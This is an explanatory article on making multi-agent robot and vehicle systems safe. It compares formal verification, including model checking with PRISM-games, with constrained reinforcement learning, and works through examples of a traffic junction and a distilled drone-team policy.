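# Formal verification and constrained reinforcement learning as routes to safe multi-agent behaviour

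## What the two routes promise

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles or programs that act in the same surroundings at the same time, such as warehouse robots, drone swarms or self-driving cars at a crossing. Such a group can do harm that none of its members would do alone. For example, two robots that each drive well in an empty aisle can meet head-on when they share it. Engineers have two main ways to guard against this. Formal verification proves, by mathematical argument or exhaustive computation, that a model of the system has a stated property. Constrained reinforcement learning trains the agents by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a numerical measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit.

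The two routes come from different fields. Formal verification developed in computer science as a way to show that hardware and software are correct. Constrained reinforcement learning rests on Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained decision processes, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026). Most results in constrained reinforcement learning concern a single agent, and the survey describes safe learning for several agents as a young area with many open problems.

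### Two vehicles at a junction

Two vehicles reach a crossroads without traffic lights. Vehicle A comes from the south and vehicle B from the east, on A's right. Either would cross safely alone, but they collide if both enter at once.

A state describes everything relevant at one moment. Here the state is the positions of both vehicles. If each vehicle can be approaching, at the line, inside the junction or clear of it, there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. An action is what an agent can do at one step, which here is to wait or advance. A reward is a number that scores each step, for instance −1 for every vehicle that has not yet crossed, so that quick crossings score best. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random with fixed probabilities, and the policies of all agents together form the joint policy.

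A Markov game consists of a set S of states, a set A_i of actions for each agent i, a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) in state s, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and joint action, not on earlier history. With one agent, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

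Neither vehicle's action alone determines the outcome, since advancing is harmless when the other vehicle waits. More generally, *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes requirements that an engineer can check one agent at a time, such as keeping clear of a wall or under a speed limit, from requirements on the joint state, such as keeping agents apart from each other.

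This becomes awkward under decentralised execution, where each agent acts on its own observations without a central controller. The joint policy is then a product of separate policies, π(a | o) = π(a_1 | o_1) × … × π(a_n | o_n), where o_i is what agent i observes. Suppose both vehicles stand at the line and each advances with probability one half. Half the time one crosses alone, a quarter of the time neither moves, and a quarter of the time they crash. Lowering the probability of advancing reduces crashes but lengthens the wait. A tie-breaking convention, such as priority for the vehicle on the right, solves the problem if each driver can see the other vehicle. Designers often train the policies centrally, with the full joint state available, and then run them on local observations. Garg and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on whether "decentralised" allows agents to exchange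 messages.

### Three meanings of "no collisions"

The strictest requirement covers every possible run. Verifiers write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), uses linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The junction requirement becomes G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B), meaning that the two vehicles are never inside at the same step. The formula (¬in_A) U clear_B means that A stays out until B is clear, and that B is eventually clear.

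Two vehicles parked at the line for ever satisfy the collision requirement. To rule that out, a designer adds F clear_A ∧ F clear_B, which requires both to cross eventually. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A safety property forbids something bad, and every run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo the violation. Goodall and colleagues call the run up to that moment a bad prefix. An automaton, a simple machine with finitely many internal states, can therefore check for violations at each step. Liveness violations have no such moment, since a vehicle that has waited for an hour may still cross.

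A weaker requirement limits the probability of violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to stay in its safe set at every step from 0 to T with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon T matters because an event with a tiny chance at every step becomes practically certain given enough time, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out. If each crossing carries a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 crossings is about 63%.

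An expected-cost constraint limits an average. The designer assigns a cost C(s, a) to unsafe states or actions and requires

J_C(π) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ c,

where E_π is the average over runs under the joint policy π and c is the limit. Suppose that a collision costs 1 and ends the run, that nothing else has a cost, and that there is no discounting (γ = 1). The expected cost then equals the share of runs with a collision, and a limit of 0.1 permits collisions in up to 10% of runs.

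What a limit on expected cost allows depends on the costs the designer assigns. Under a limit of 0.1 per run, if every step of contact costs 1 and a collision lasts five steps, only 2% of runs may contain one. If the designer assigns a scrape a total cost of 0.2, half of all runs may contain one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. A limit of 0.1 on the expected count therefore guarantees a collision probability of at most 10%. The converse does not hold, because a team that collides in 5% of runs, for ten steps each time, meets a 10% probability bound but has an expected count of 0.5, five times the limit.

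When taking more risk brings more reward, the best policy under the 10% limit uses the whole allowance, so the 10% is not a remote worst case. Kushwaha and colleagues add that the best policy may have to randomise to land exactly on the limit. For example, if a slow way of crossing never causes collisions and a fast one causes them in 40% of runs, a team that picks the fast one for a quarter of its runs has collisions in 10% of them on average.

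Discounting loosens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts as only 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so a limit of 0.1 would allow about three-quarters of all runs to end in a collision at that step. From step 230 onwards, a collision counts as less than 0.1, so a team could crash in every run and still meet the limit. Goodall and colleagues warn that a policy can lower its discounted cost by delaying violations far into the future.

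Papers differ in whether they discount the safety cost. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports that many benchmark tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode, although its own theory uses discounted totals. Comparing the cost with the limit makes sense only if both are on the same scale. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) remove the discount from the safety cost. They add cost only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode, so the episode's total equals its worst violation, whenever that occurs.

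### The constrained Markov game

Adding safety costs and limits to a Markov game produces a constrained Markov game. In the cooperative case the agents share one reward r, and the task is to

maximise J_R(π) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], subject to J_Cj(π) ≤ c_j for every cost j.

At the junction, one cost function might count collisions and another episodes of hard braking. An average limit suits hard braking fairly well, because passengers can tolerate some of it, but is a poor fit for collisions.

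The general definition in Kushwaha and colleagues allows each agent its own reward and costs. Because there is then no single quantity to maximise, researchers look for a safe equilibrium, which is a joint policy that stays within the cost limits and under which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Most existing work is on cooperative teams.

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a collision happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this guarantees little, because even with a penalty of 100, an agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. With that penalty, if hurrying gains 2 points and raises the chance of a collision by one percentage point, the expected loss is 1 point, so the agent does better by hurrying. Garg and colleagues note that some finite penalty is large enough to make the best policy safe,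 but very large penalties make rewards vary so much that training suffers. In the collision-avoidance studies they review, penalty-based training reached 100% safety with few agents, but violations rose above 3% with eight agents in one study and with twenty in another.

Separating cost from reward still leaves the problem, specific to teams, of working out whose action caused the cost. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying one large load past an obstacle. One has to push sideways while the other two keep going forward. If training assigns all three equal blame for a bump, their corrections conflict and the team gets stuck.

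### What goes in and what comes out

A verifier takes a model and a property and returns either a proof or a counterexample. Model checking is the form of verification in which an algorithm examines every reachable state. The checker runs the automaton for bad prefixes alongside the model, so that each combined state records where the vehicles are and whether a violation has happened. It then determines whether any violating state is reachable.

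At the junction, the checker starts with both vehicles approaching and follows every joint action to every possible next state until it finds no new states. If the vehicles may act freely, it soon finds a path on which both reach the line, advance and end up inside together. That path is the counterexample, and an engineer can use it to identify the fault. If B must go first when both stand at the line, and neither may enter while the other is inside, the search covers every reachable state without finding a collision, which proves the property. For models with probabilities, a checker can also compute values such as the chance of a collision within 100 steps.

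A formal proof of safety applies to a model of the system, so the guarantee does not cover anything relevant to safety that the model omits. Könighofer and colleagues make this point about shields, but it applies to any verification. For example, if the model assumes that braking vehicles stop at the line, vehicles can collide on an icy road even though the proof is still valid.

A constrained learner does not need the transition probabilities. It learns a policy, usually represented by neural networks, from records of states, actions, rewards and costs collected in a simulator or in real operation. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates reward and cost and adjusts the policy, often using a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the cost exceeds its limit. The resulting policy has no safety certificate, only an average over sampled runs as evidence. Even 1,000 test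 runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of about 0.3%.

Mestres and colleagues prove a theorem about learning for a single agent that starts from a safe policy. With high probability, throughout a fixed number of updates, any excess over the limit stays below the bias of the algorithm's estimates plus a term that shrinks as the number of runs per update grows. Estimates ten times as precise require a hundred times as many runs per update, and the required number also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in the policy. The team also deployed the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledges that the practical version did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

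Some methods only check whether a finished policy or plan has the property, and do not repair faults. Others only optimise, and rely on the cost limit for safety. A third group uses proof to restrict the available actions and lets the learner optimise within the restriction. Shields do this by blocking or replacing actions that could lead to a violation, and control barrier functions can do a similar job for continuous motion. The attraction is that, as long as the model is right, poor learning slows the system down without making it unsafe. For example, a badly trained vehicle that has to obey the two junction rules may hesitate at the line, but it will not hit the other vehicle.

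Garg and colleagues rated these families in 2023. They found that shielding offers guarantees in theory and in practice if the designer knows the dynamics, meaning how the system moves in response to its controls. Constrained multi-agent learning does not require known dynamics, but they found that its guarantees hold only in theory, because working implementations rely on approximations that the theorems exclude.

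### How the number of agents defeats exhaustive checking

Any computer can handle sixteen states, but the problem becomes difficult as agents are added. One example is a group of robots on a 10 by 10 grid, where each robot can move in four directions or stay where it is.

| Robots | Combinations of positions | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 |
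| 4 | 100 million | 625 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 3,125 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 15,625 |

Five robots have 100^5 = 10^10 combinations of positions and 5^5 = 3,125 joint actions in each, or about 31 trillion pairs of state and joint action. Excluding those in which two robots share a cell still leaves about 9 billion combinations of positions. Giving each robot a battery gauge with ten levels would multiply the number of states by another 100,000. This exponential growth is called state explosion.

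Könighofer and colleagues say that current shielding methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Exact optimisation is limited to far fewer states. When the model is available, linear programming can find the best policy under expected-cost limits, using one variable for every pair of state and action. Goodall and colleagues say that this becomes intractable somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states, and two robots on the grid already have 10,000.

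Learning avoids the enumeration. Five separate policies with five possible actions each need 25 output values in total, whereas a single controller that scores every joint action needs 3,125. But learning only draws on the states visited in training. Ten million simulated steps cover at most one in a thousand of the possible arrangements of the five robots, and a rare dangerous arrangement may be among the rest.

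Abstraction reduces the number of states that verification must check by replacing the real system with a simplified model. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest dropping features such as the temperature or the destination, which do not affect whether it hits a building. Another option is to analyse the robots two at a time. Five robots form ten pairs, each with 10,000 combinations of positions, which is trivial to check. However, safety in every pair does not guarantee safety for the team. A robot in a narrow corridor can avoid the robot in front by reversing, or the robot behind by driving forward, but it cannot do both at once. Garg and colleagues note that one family of pairwise methods loses its guarantee for this reason.

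### Four questions for every method

Designers need a model of how vehicles brake and what each driver can see before they can prove anything about the junction. For training, they need a simulator or a safe place for the agents to practise, and a cost function that reflects the harm they care about.

A method's guarantee may hold on every run, with some probability over a stated horizon, or on average. It may apply during training or only to the finished policy, and it may depend on every agent following the agreed rules.

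The time available for a computation depends on when it runs. A proof completed before deployment can take hours without delaying vehicles on the road, but a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step must finish each solution before the vehicle needs its next command.

The natural way to measure how much reward a team gives up for safety is to compare it with the same team without the safety requirement. Vehicles that never enter a junction are perfectly safe but useless. A rule that admits one vehicle at a time is far better, though it also delays vehicles whose paths would not cross.

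## Solving a small game exactly with a model checker

For a game as small as the junction, a model checker can compute the best guarantee a driver can have and the rule that achieves it. PRISM-games is a free program that does this for stochastic games, also called Markov games. Early versions handled only games in which agents take turns. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended the program to agents that move at the same time, like two drivers who must each act before seeing what the other does.

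### Writing the model

A model consists of modules, each with variables that take finitely many values. The module for vehicle A might have a variable a that equals 0 at the line, 1 inside the junction and 2 beyond it. Commands state how the variables change, for example:

`[goA] a=0 -> 0.9:(a'=1) + 0.1:(a'=0)`

If A is at the line, the action goA takes it inside with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.1, perhaps because the engine stalls. The modeller assigns each module to a player, who chooses among the commands whose conditions hold. A command can also list several actions, such as `[goA,goB]`, so that its effect depends on what both vehicles do. Separate lines of the model attach rewards or costs to states and actions.

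The program then builds the whole game before analysing it, as *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains.

### Asking a question in rPATL

Questions to PRISM-games are formulas in rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards, which Chen, Forejt and colleagues defined in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. It combines temporal operators such as "until" with double brackets that name a coalition of players. The formula

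⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [¬crash U≤10 clear_A]

is true if A has a strategy that gets it across within ten steps and without a crash, with probability at least 0.9, whatever B does. "Strategy" is the verifiers' word for a policy. Writing Pmax=? instead of P≥0.9 asks for the highest probability that A can guarantee.

The operator R does the same for expected totals. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of checking whether a robot can keep its expected number of crashes before reaching its goal at or below 1.5, however the other robot behaves. A model checker can therefore prove that a team meets an expected-cost constraint as well as probability requirements.

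The result depends heavily on the choice of coalition. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ treats B as an opponent, which is a sensible precaution with an unknown driver but too pessimistic for a teammate. With ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩, the model checker computes what the two can achieve together. The result also depends on the goal. Since parked vehicles never collide, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ Pmax=? [G ¬crash] equals 1, so a useful property must also require progress.

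### Two vehicles at the line, solved by hand

Suppose both vehicles stand at the line. At each step each driver either waits or advances, without seeing the other's choice. If exactly one advances, it crosses alone and the standoff is resolved. If both advance, they crash. If both wait, nothing changes except that one step has gone. The question is

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤k resolved],

the highest probability with which A can ensure that the standoff ends safely within k steps, even if B is trying to prevent it.

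Let v_n be the answer with n steps left. With no steps left A has failed, so v_0 = 0. With n steps left, A's chance of success depends on both choices:

| | B advances | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | 0 | 1 |
| A waits | 1 | v_(n−1) |

In this matrix game, A picks a row to make the number large, and B picks a column to make it small. If B can predict A's choice, B copies it, and they either crash by both advancing or run out of time by both waiting. A does better by advancing with some probability p. If B advances, A then succeeds with probability 1 − p. If B waits, A succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)v_(n−1). A chooses p to make the smaller of these two probabilities as large as possible, which happens when they are equal.

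In the first iteration, one step is left and v_0 = 0, so the equation is 1 − p = p. This gives p = 1/2 and v_1 = 1/2.

In the second iteration, with two steps left, the bottom-right entry is 1/2, so the equation becomes 1 − p = p + (1 − p)/2. This gives p = 1/3 and v_2 = 2/3.

*Third iteration (three steps left).* The same calculation with 2/3 in the corner gives p = 1/4 and v_3 = 3/4.

With two steps available, A can therefore guarantee a safe end with probability 2/3. To do this, A advances with probability 1/3 at the first step and, if both vehicles are still at the line, with probability 1/2 at the second. A cannot guarantee more, because B can hold A to 2/3 by using the same probabilities. With n steps, the highest probability A can guarantee is v_n = n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine steps and 99% for 99.

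PRISM-games performs this calculation for every state. In each round, it builds the state's table from the previous round's values, averaging over any random outcomes, and solves it by linear programming. For instance, if the drivers manage to swerve in 20% of double entries, the top-left entry becomes 0.2, and the first round gives p = 5/9 and v_1 = 5/9.

This backward calculation is exact when the question has a step limit. For questions without a limit, the program uses value iteration, which repeats the rounds until the values hardly change. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that this stopping rule does not bound the error. In the junction example, the values v_n approach 1, but a calculation that stopped once the relative change fell below one in a million would end after about 1,000 rounds at 0.999, leaving an error about a thousand times the threshold. PRISM-games can avoid some of this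 error by first searching the game's graph for states whose value is exactly 0 or 1.

No strategy for A attains the limit of 1, although A can get arbitrarily close to it. If A never advances, B can wait for ever, and if A ever advances with positive probability, B can choose that moment to cause a crash.

### Getting the best strategy without training

The hand calculation produced a strategy as well as a probability. Finding a strategy this way is called strategy synthesis, and it lets a model checker optimise as well as check. It needs no trial runs and has no sampling error, because the model already contains every transition probability. PRISM-games can synthesise a strategy for every type of property it supports, then combine that strategy with the game to check other properties. For example, an engineer could fix A's safest strategy and then compute how long B has to wait.

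If the vehicles act as a team (⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩), the probability of a safe end within one step rises from 1/2 to 1, because the drivers can agree that A will advance while B waits.

Many agents are neither opponents nor a single team, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended the model checker to handle questions about Nash equilibria, which are joint strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The program looks for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff for two coalitions. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method to more than two coalitions.

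A game can have several equilibria, so finding one does not settle what the agents should do. At the junction, "A goes first" and "B goes first" are both equilibria in which both vehicles cross safely. If A follows one and B follows the other, they either crash or both wait. PRISM-games chooses between such equilibria by a fixed rule, but the real vehicles still need to receive the same solution.

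Whether the agents take turns or move simultaneously can also change the best strategy. In a model of investors in a futures market, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that one investor could guarantee an expected profit over three months of 3.75 when the players took turns and about 4.33 when they decided simultaneously. In the simultaneous game, the investor's best strategy is to invest in the first month with probability about 0.49. A rival who cannot see the decision cannot reliably invest at the same time to reduce the profit.

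### Published cases and running times

In the case closest to the junction, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid and each try to reach the other's corner. They can move straight or diagonally towards their goals, and obstacles push a robot into a neighbouring direction with probability 0.25. If the second robot acts as an opponent, the first can guarantee a crash-free arrival with probability 0.912 on a 5 × 5 grid, 0.939 on a 10 × 10 grid and 0.958 on a 20 × 20 grid. If they cooperate and have unlimited time, both arrive with probability 1 on every grid from 4 × 4 upwards.

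A tight time limit complicates cooperation. If both robots take the diagonal on a grid with an odd number of rows, they are likely to meet in the middle. With a little time to spare, in the best equilibrium one robot takes the diagonal and the other takes a longer route, so their chances of success are unequal.

The table gives some of the larger cases that Kwiatkowska and colleagues solved on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory.

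| System | Agents | States | What the program computed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on a 24 × 24 grid | 2 | 330,626 | One robot's guaranteed chance of arriving within 24 steps | 4 minutes |
| The same robots | 2 | 330,626 | The best equilibrium for both within 24 steps | 29 minutes |
| Futures market over 48 months | 3 | 1,972,773 | One investor's guaranteed profit | 53 minutes |
| Users of a shared radio channel | 3 | 3,334,681 | The lowest expected cost two users can guarantee until they have sent their messages | 69 minutes |
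| A network user and service providers | 7 | 714,849 | The lowest expected cost the user can guarantee | 113 minutes |

The seven-agent model took the longest, although it has far fewer states than the radio channel model. Running time depends heavily on the number of choices in each state, and users of the radio channel usually have only one. When players have more than one choice in almost every state, the model checker could handle hundreds of thousands of states for worst-case questions and tens of thousands for equilibria within the two-hour limit.

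Equilibria are slow to compute because the program has to find all of them in each state's table before it can pick the best. If two teams each have two robots, and each robot has four moves, then each team has 16 joint actions. Each team might play any subset of these with positive probability, which gives more than 4.2 billion pairs of subsets. In tests by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the faster of two solvers took about 40 minutes on a single randomly generated table of this size. Value iteration may need to solve one such table for every state in every round.

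Sampling can handle larger models but gives up exactness. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) simulate randomly chosen strategies and report confidence intervals. They note that sampling easily handles models with billions of states. However, their models have a single decision-maker, and sampling in finite time cannot rule out that a better strategy exists. In a safety analysis, sampling may therefore miss the opponent's most dangerous strategy.

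### Limits that faster computers do not remove

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problems. Complexity theory measures how the time or memory a problem needs grows with the size of its description. Its results concern the hardest cases, so individual systems may be much easier.

The easiest setting is a cooperative team that acts as one decision-maker, sees the whole state and knows the model. Linear programming can find an optimal policy for this team in time polynomial in the number of joint states and actions, so the main obstacle is state explosion.

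When two players with opposite goals move simultaneously, computing the value of the game is in PSPACE, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. When each of two players wants to reach a target, finding an equilibrium that holds in every state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. Both results assume that the players know the model and see the full state. In the worst case, value iteration needs exponentially many rounds, even for a rough answer.

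Robots with their own cameras observe only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning for a single agent with partial observations is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon no longer than the number of states. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved a stronger result for teams in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). Deciding whether a team can reach a given expected reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve the problem in general. Their result assumes a known model, a shared reward, a finite horizon and agents that act only on their own observations. It holds even for two agents whose combined observations would reveal the state.

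Even a small game can have a very large number of possible policies. Suppose two drivers in fog each choose between waiting and advancing at five steps, and each gets one yes-or-no sensor reading between consecutive steps. A driver can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories of readings, so there are 2^31, or about 2 billion, deterministic policies per driver and about 4.6 × 10^18 joint policies for the pair.

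Engineers may want distributed controllers that satisfy a temporal-logic formula on every infinite run, whatever their environment does. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (1990), Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such controllers exist. Their proof uses two controllers that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate, with no limit on their memory. If the engineer fixes the size of each controller in advance, the question becomes decidable because there are only finitely many candidates. It is also decidable for controllers arranged in a chain in which each passes information to the next, but deciding it can still take an enormous amount of computation.

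PRISM-games avoids the last two problems by assuming that every player sees the whole state. It also treats a coalition as one player, so its answer for ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ may rely on a shared random choice, such as a coin toss that decides who goes first. Vehicles without a communication link cannot make that choice together. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study games with distributed randomisation in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* and have built an implementation on PRISM-games.

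### When a proof about the model holds for the real system

If a model checker proves that no run of a model contains a collision, the result also holds for the real system, provided that every real run corresponds to some run of the model. Extra runs in the model don't invalidate a safety proof, but they can make the checker's answer too pessimistic. If the model omits a real run, the system may collide despite the proof. For a proof about probabilities, the model must also contain the true probabilities or ranges that include them.

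The two-robot case shows how easily a model can leave something out. The model defines a crash as both robots being in the same cell. On a grid with an even number of rows, two robots that follow the diagonal from opposite corners reach neighbouring cells and then swap places, which the model does not count as a crash, although physical robots would collide head-on. The opponent can also only move towards its own goal, so the worst-case guarantee does not cover a robot that breaks down or reverses.

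Errors in the probabilities compound over time. A robot that must succeed at twelve steps in a row has a 54% chance of doing so if its success rate per step is 95%, but only 48% if the rate is 94%. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) handles this by replacing each uncertain probability with an interval and adding an imaginary opponent, called nature, that picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. On a 12 × 12 grid, an uncertainty of ±0.01 lowered one robot's guaranteed chance of arriving within 12 steps from 0.52 to 0.42.

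For worst-case questions between two coalitions, this protection less than doubled the running time in the benchmarks of He and Parker's main comparison, which include models with over two million states. It can slow the search for equilibria much more. Finding the best equilibrium on the 12 × 12 grid took 9 seconds with exact probabilities and 48 minutes with intervals. For another question about the same robots, no equilibrium held across the whole range of probabilities.

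Widening the intervals cannot add an event that the modeller left out, such as the reversing robot, and this limit matters for safety. It arises because He and Parker's method requires every transition to have either zero probability throughout its interval or positive probability throughout it.

Finally, the deployed agents have to follow the strategies in the model. An engineer can copy a table of actions and probabilities directly into a controller. *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems* (Liu and Li, 2024) combines PRISM-games with learning for warehouse robots. When neural networks choose the actions, a proof also has to cover what the networks do.

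## Checking a trained drone team after the fact

Model checkers such as PRISM, the program that PRISM-games extends, work on finite lists of rules. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on decimal numbers, so it does not fit this format. Engineers can instead train a simpler policy to imitate the network, a process called distillation, and verify the simpler policy. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for teams of three, five and seven simulated drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Verification began after the drones had finished training, so it did not influence what they learned.

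The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone moves one cell or stays put, and sends one of 128 possible messages to any drone within 8 cells. It can see a target only from 2 cells away, so the messages matter. The team earns 10 points for each target and 100 for capturing all three, and loses 1 point per collision. There was no separate limit on collisions during training. The trained teams completed 73.8% of their missions.

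### Four stages from network to model checker

A drone's raw observation consists of 14 numbers, which describe its position and velocity, what it can see and how many neighbours it has. Imitations trained on these numbers alone chose the network's action in only 78.2% of cases. In the first stage, Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features that were more informative, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within message range. Position and distance features raised agreement to 89.4%. Adding message features raised it to 94.7%, and adding task features, such as the time left, raised it to 97.9%.

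The second stage trains a decision tree for each drone, a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within 3.5 cells, in which each branch ends in a leaf that specifies an action. Each tree for the five-drone team contains about 1,800 questions, of which at most 15 are used for any one decision. Farooq and Iqbal trained the trees on 100,000 decisions from 1,000 recorded runs and measured the 97.9% agreement on 20,000 other decisions. The networks also have a memory of earlier steps, while the trees use a short record of recent rewards and moves instead.

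In the third stage, a program translates the trees into PRISM's language. Positions, velocities, messages and captured targets become integer variables, and each question becomes a condition on them. For example, a distance of at most 3.5 becomes a squared distance of at most 12, which is equivalent on a grid. Because the trees fix every action, the result is a Markov chain, a model with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each possible next state.

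Each leaf in this model has a measured reliability, 94% on average. The model takes the leaf's action with that probability and a random other action the rest of the time. It also chooses the drones' starting positions uniformly at random from the grid. The placement presumably rules out shared cells, because if five drones were placed independently, at least two would share a cell in about 2.5% of runs, far more than the collision probability that Farooq and Iqbal report.

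The fourth stage is the checking. One drone's variables allow about 94 million combinations, and two drones together have about 8.8 × 10^15, although PRISM finds that only about 160,000 of these are reachable. Larger groups soon become too big, so Farooq and Iqbal check the drones two at a time. They then use the union bound, a rule of probability which states that the chance of at least one event is no larger than the sum of the separate chances:

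P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), summed over all pairs.

Five drones form 10 pairs, and seven form 21. If each of 10 pairs collides in 0.03% of runs, the team has a collision in at most 0.3% of runs, whether or not the collisions are independent. For three drones, Farooq and Iqbal could also analyse the whole team at once, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%. Summing over pairs gave 0.12%, so the bound loses little precision here.

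The messages and positions of the other drones also affect what a pair does. Farooq and Iqbal model those other drones as behaving randomly, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 further simulated runs. They sort a drone's situation into 48 types and count what drones did in each, with a median of 87 samples per type. So although the union bound is a theorem, the pair probabilities that go into it are estimates. If drones in one type of situation make a certain move 3% of the time, 87 independent samples have about a 7% chance of missing that move.

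### What the check found

Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties of the five-drone team: five about safety, six about progress on the task and seven about cooperation. The team met 16 of them, including all five safety properties. They also ran 10,000 simulations of the original networks to see whether the results carried over.

| Property | Requirement | Model built from trees | Original networks, simulated |
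|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The team failed the requirement to capture all targets and one on dividing up roles, which it met in 68.8% of runs instead of the required 75%. The individual results are more informative than the total of 16. One property, that every run eventually ends, is certain to hold because the simulator stops after 200 steps. Another requires at least three captures in at least 70% of runs, and the team passed it. But there are only three targets, so this appears to be the same event as capturing all of them, to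 which the model gave a probability of 43.8%. Unless the two properties count captures differently, one of the results is wrong.

The times below are for an ordinary desktop computer with a 12-core processor and 32 GB of memory.

| Drones | Pairs | Building the models | Checking | Total | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 minutes | 16.2 minutes | 18.3 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 | 8.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes | 52.2 minutes | 3.2 GB |
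| 7 | 21 | 34.2 minutes | 192 minutes | 3 hours 46 minutes | 12.4 GB |

The number of pairs grows sevenfold from three drones to seven, and the total time grows about twelvefold. Farooq and Iqbal expect teams of more than seven or eight drones to need a further level of grouping.

How the drones communicate made a large difference to the checking. Farooq and Iqbal repeated the process with two other kinds of trained team, in which each message is a list of 64 decimal numbers instead of one of 128 codes. To fit these messages into PRISM, the researchers had to sort them into 128 groups, which lost information. The trees then agreed with the networks in only 85–86% of decisions, and checking took about three hours instead of 52 minutes. The teams with coded messages completed slightly more missions than the others, so choosing a form of communication that is easy to verify did not reduce performance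 here.

### Whether the result holds for the networks

The model checker analysed the trees, but the drones fly with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that connects the two. If the tree and the network disagree on a fraction ε of decisions, and a run lasts H steps, then

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε,

where p is the probability of a collision during the run. To see why, imagine starting both policies from the same state and exposing them to the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement. On average a disagreement occurs at a given step with probability ε, so the chance of at least one in H steps is no more than H × ε. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to a collision.

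For the five drones, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is uninformative, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even at 97.9% agreement, there are about four disagreements per drone in a run of 200 steps.

To bring the bound down to the 1% limit, 200 × ε would have to be at most 0.007, so ε could be at most 0.000035. The tree would have to agree with the network on about 99.997% of decisions, or all but one in 28,600. That figure counts only one decision per step, but five drones make five, so covering all of them would require about 99.9993% agreement.

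Larger trees still fall far short of the agreement needed. When the limit rose from 15 to 20 questions per decision, the trees more than doubled in size, but agreement rose only to 98.3%. The test would also have to be larger, because even if a tree matched the network on all 20,000 test decisions, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.00015 at 95% confidence, and the bound would then allow collisions in 3% of runs.

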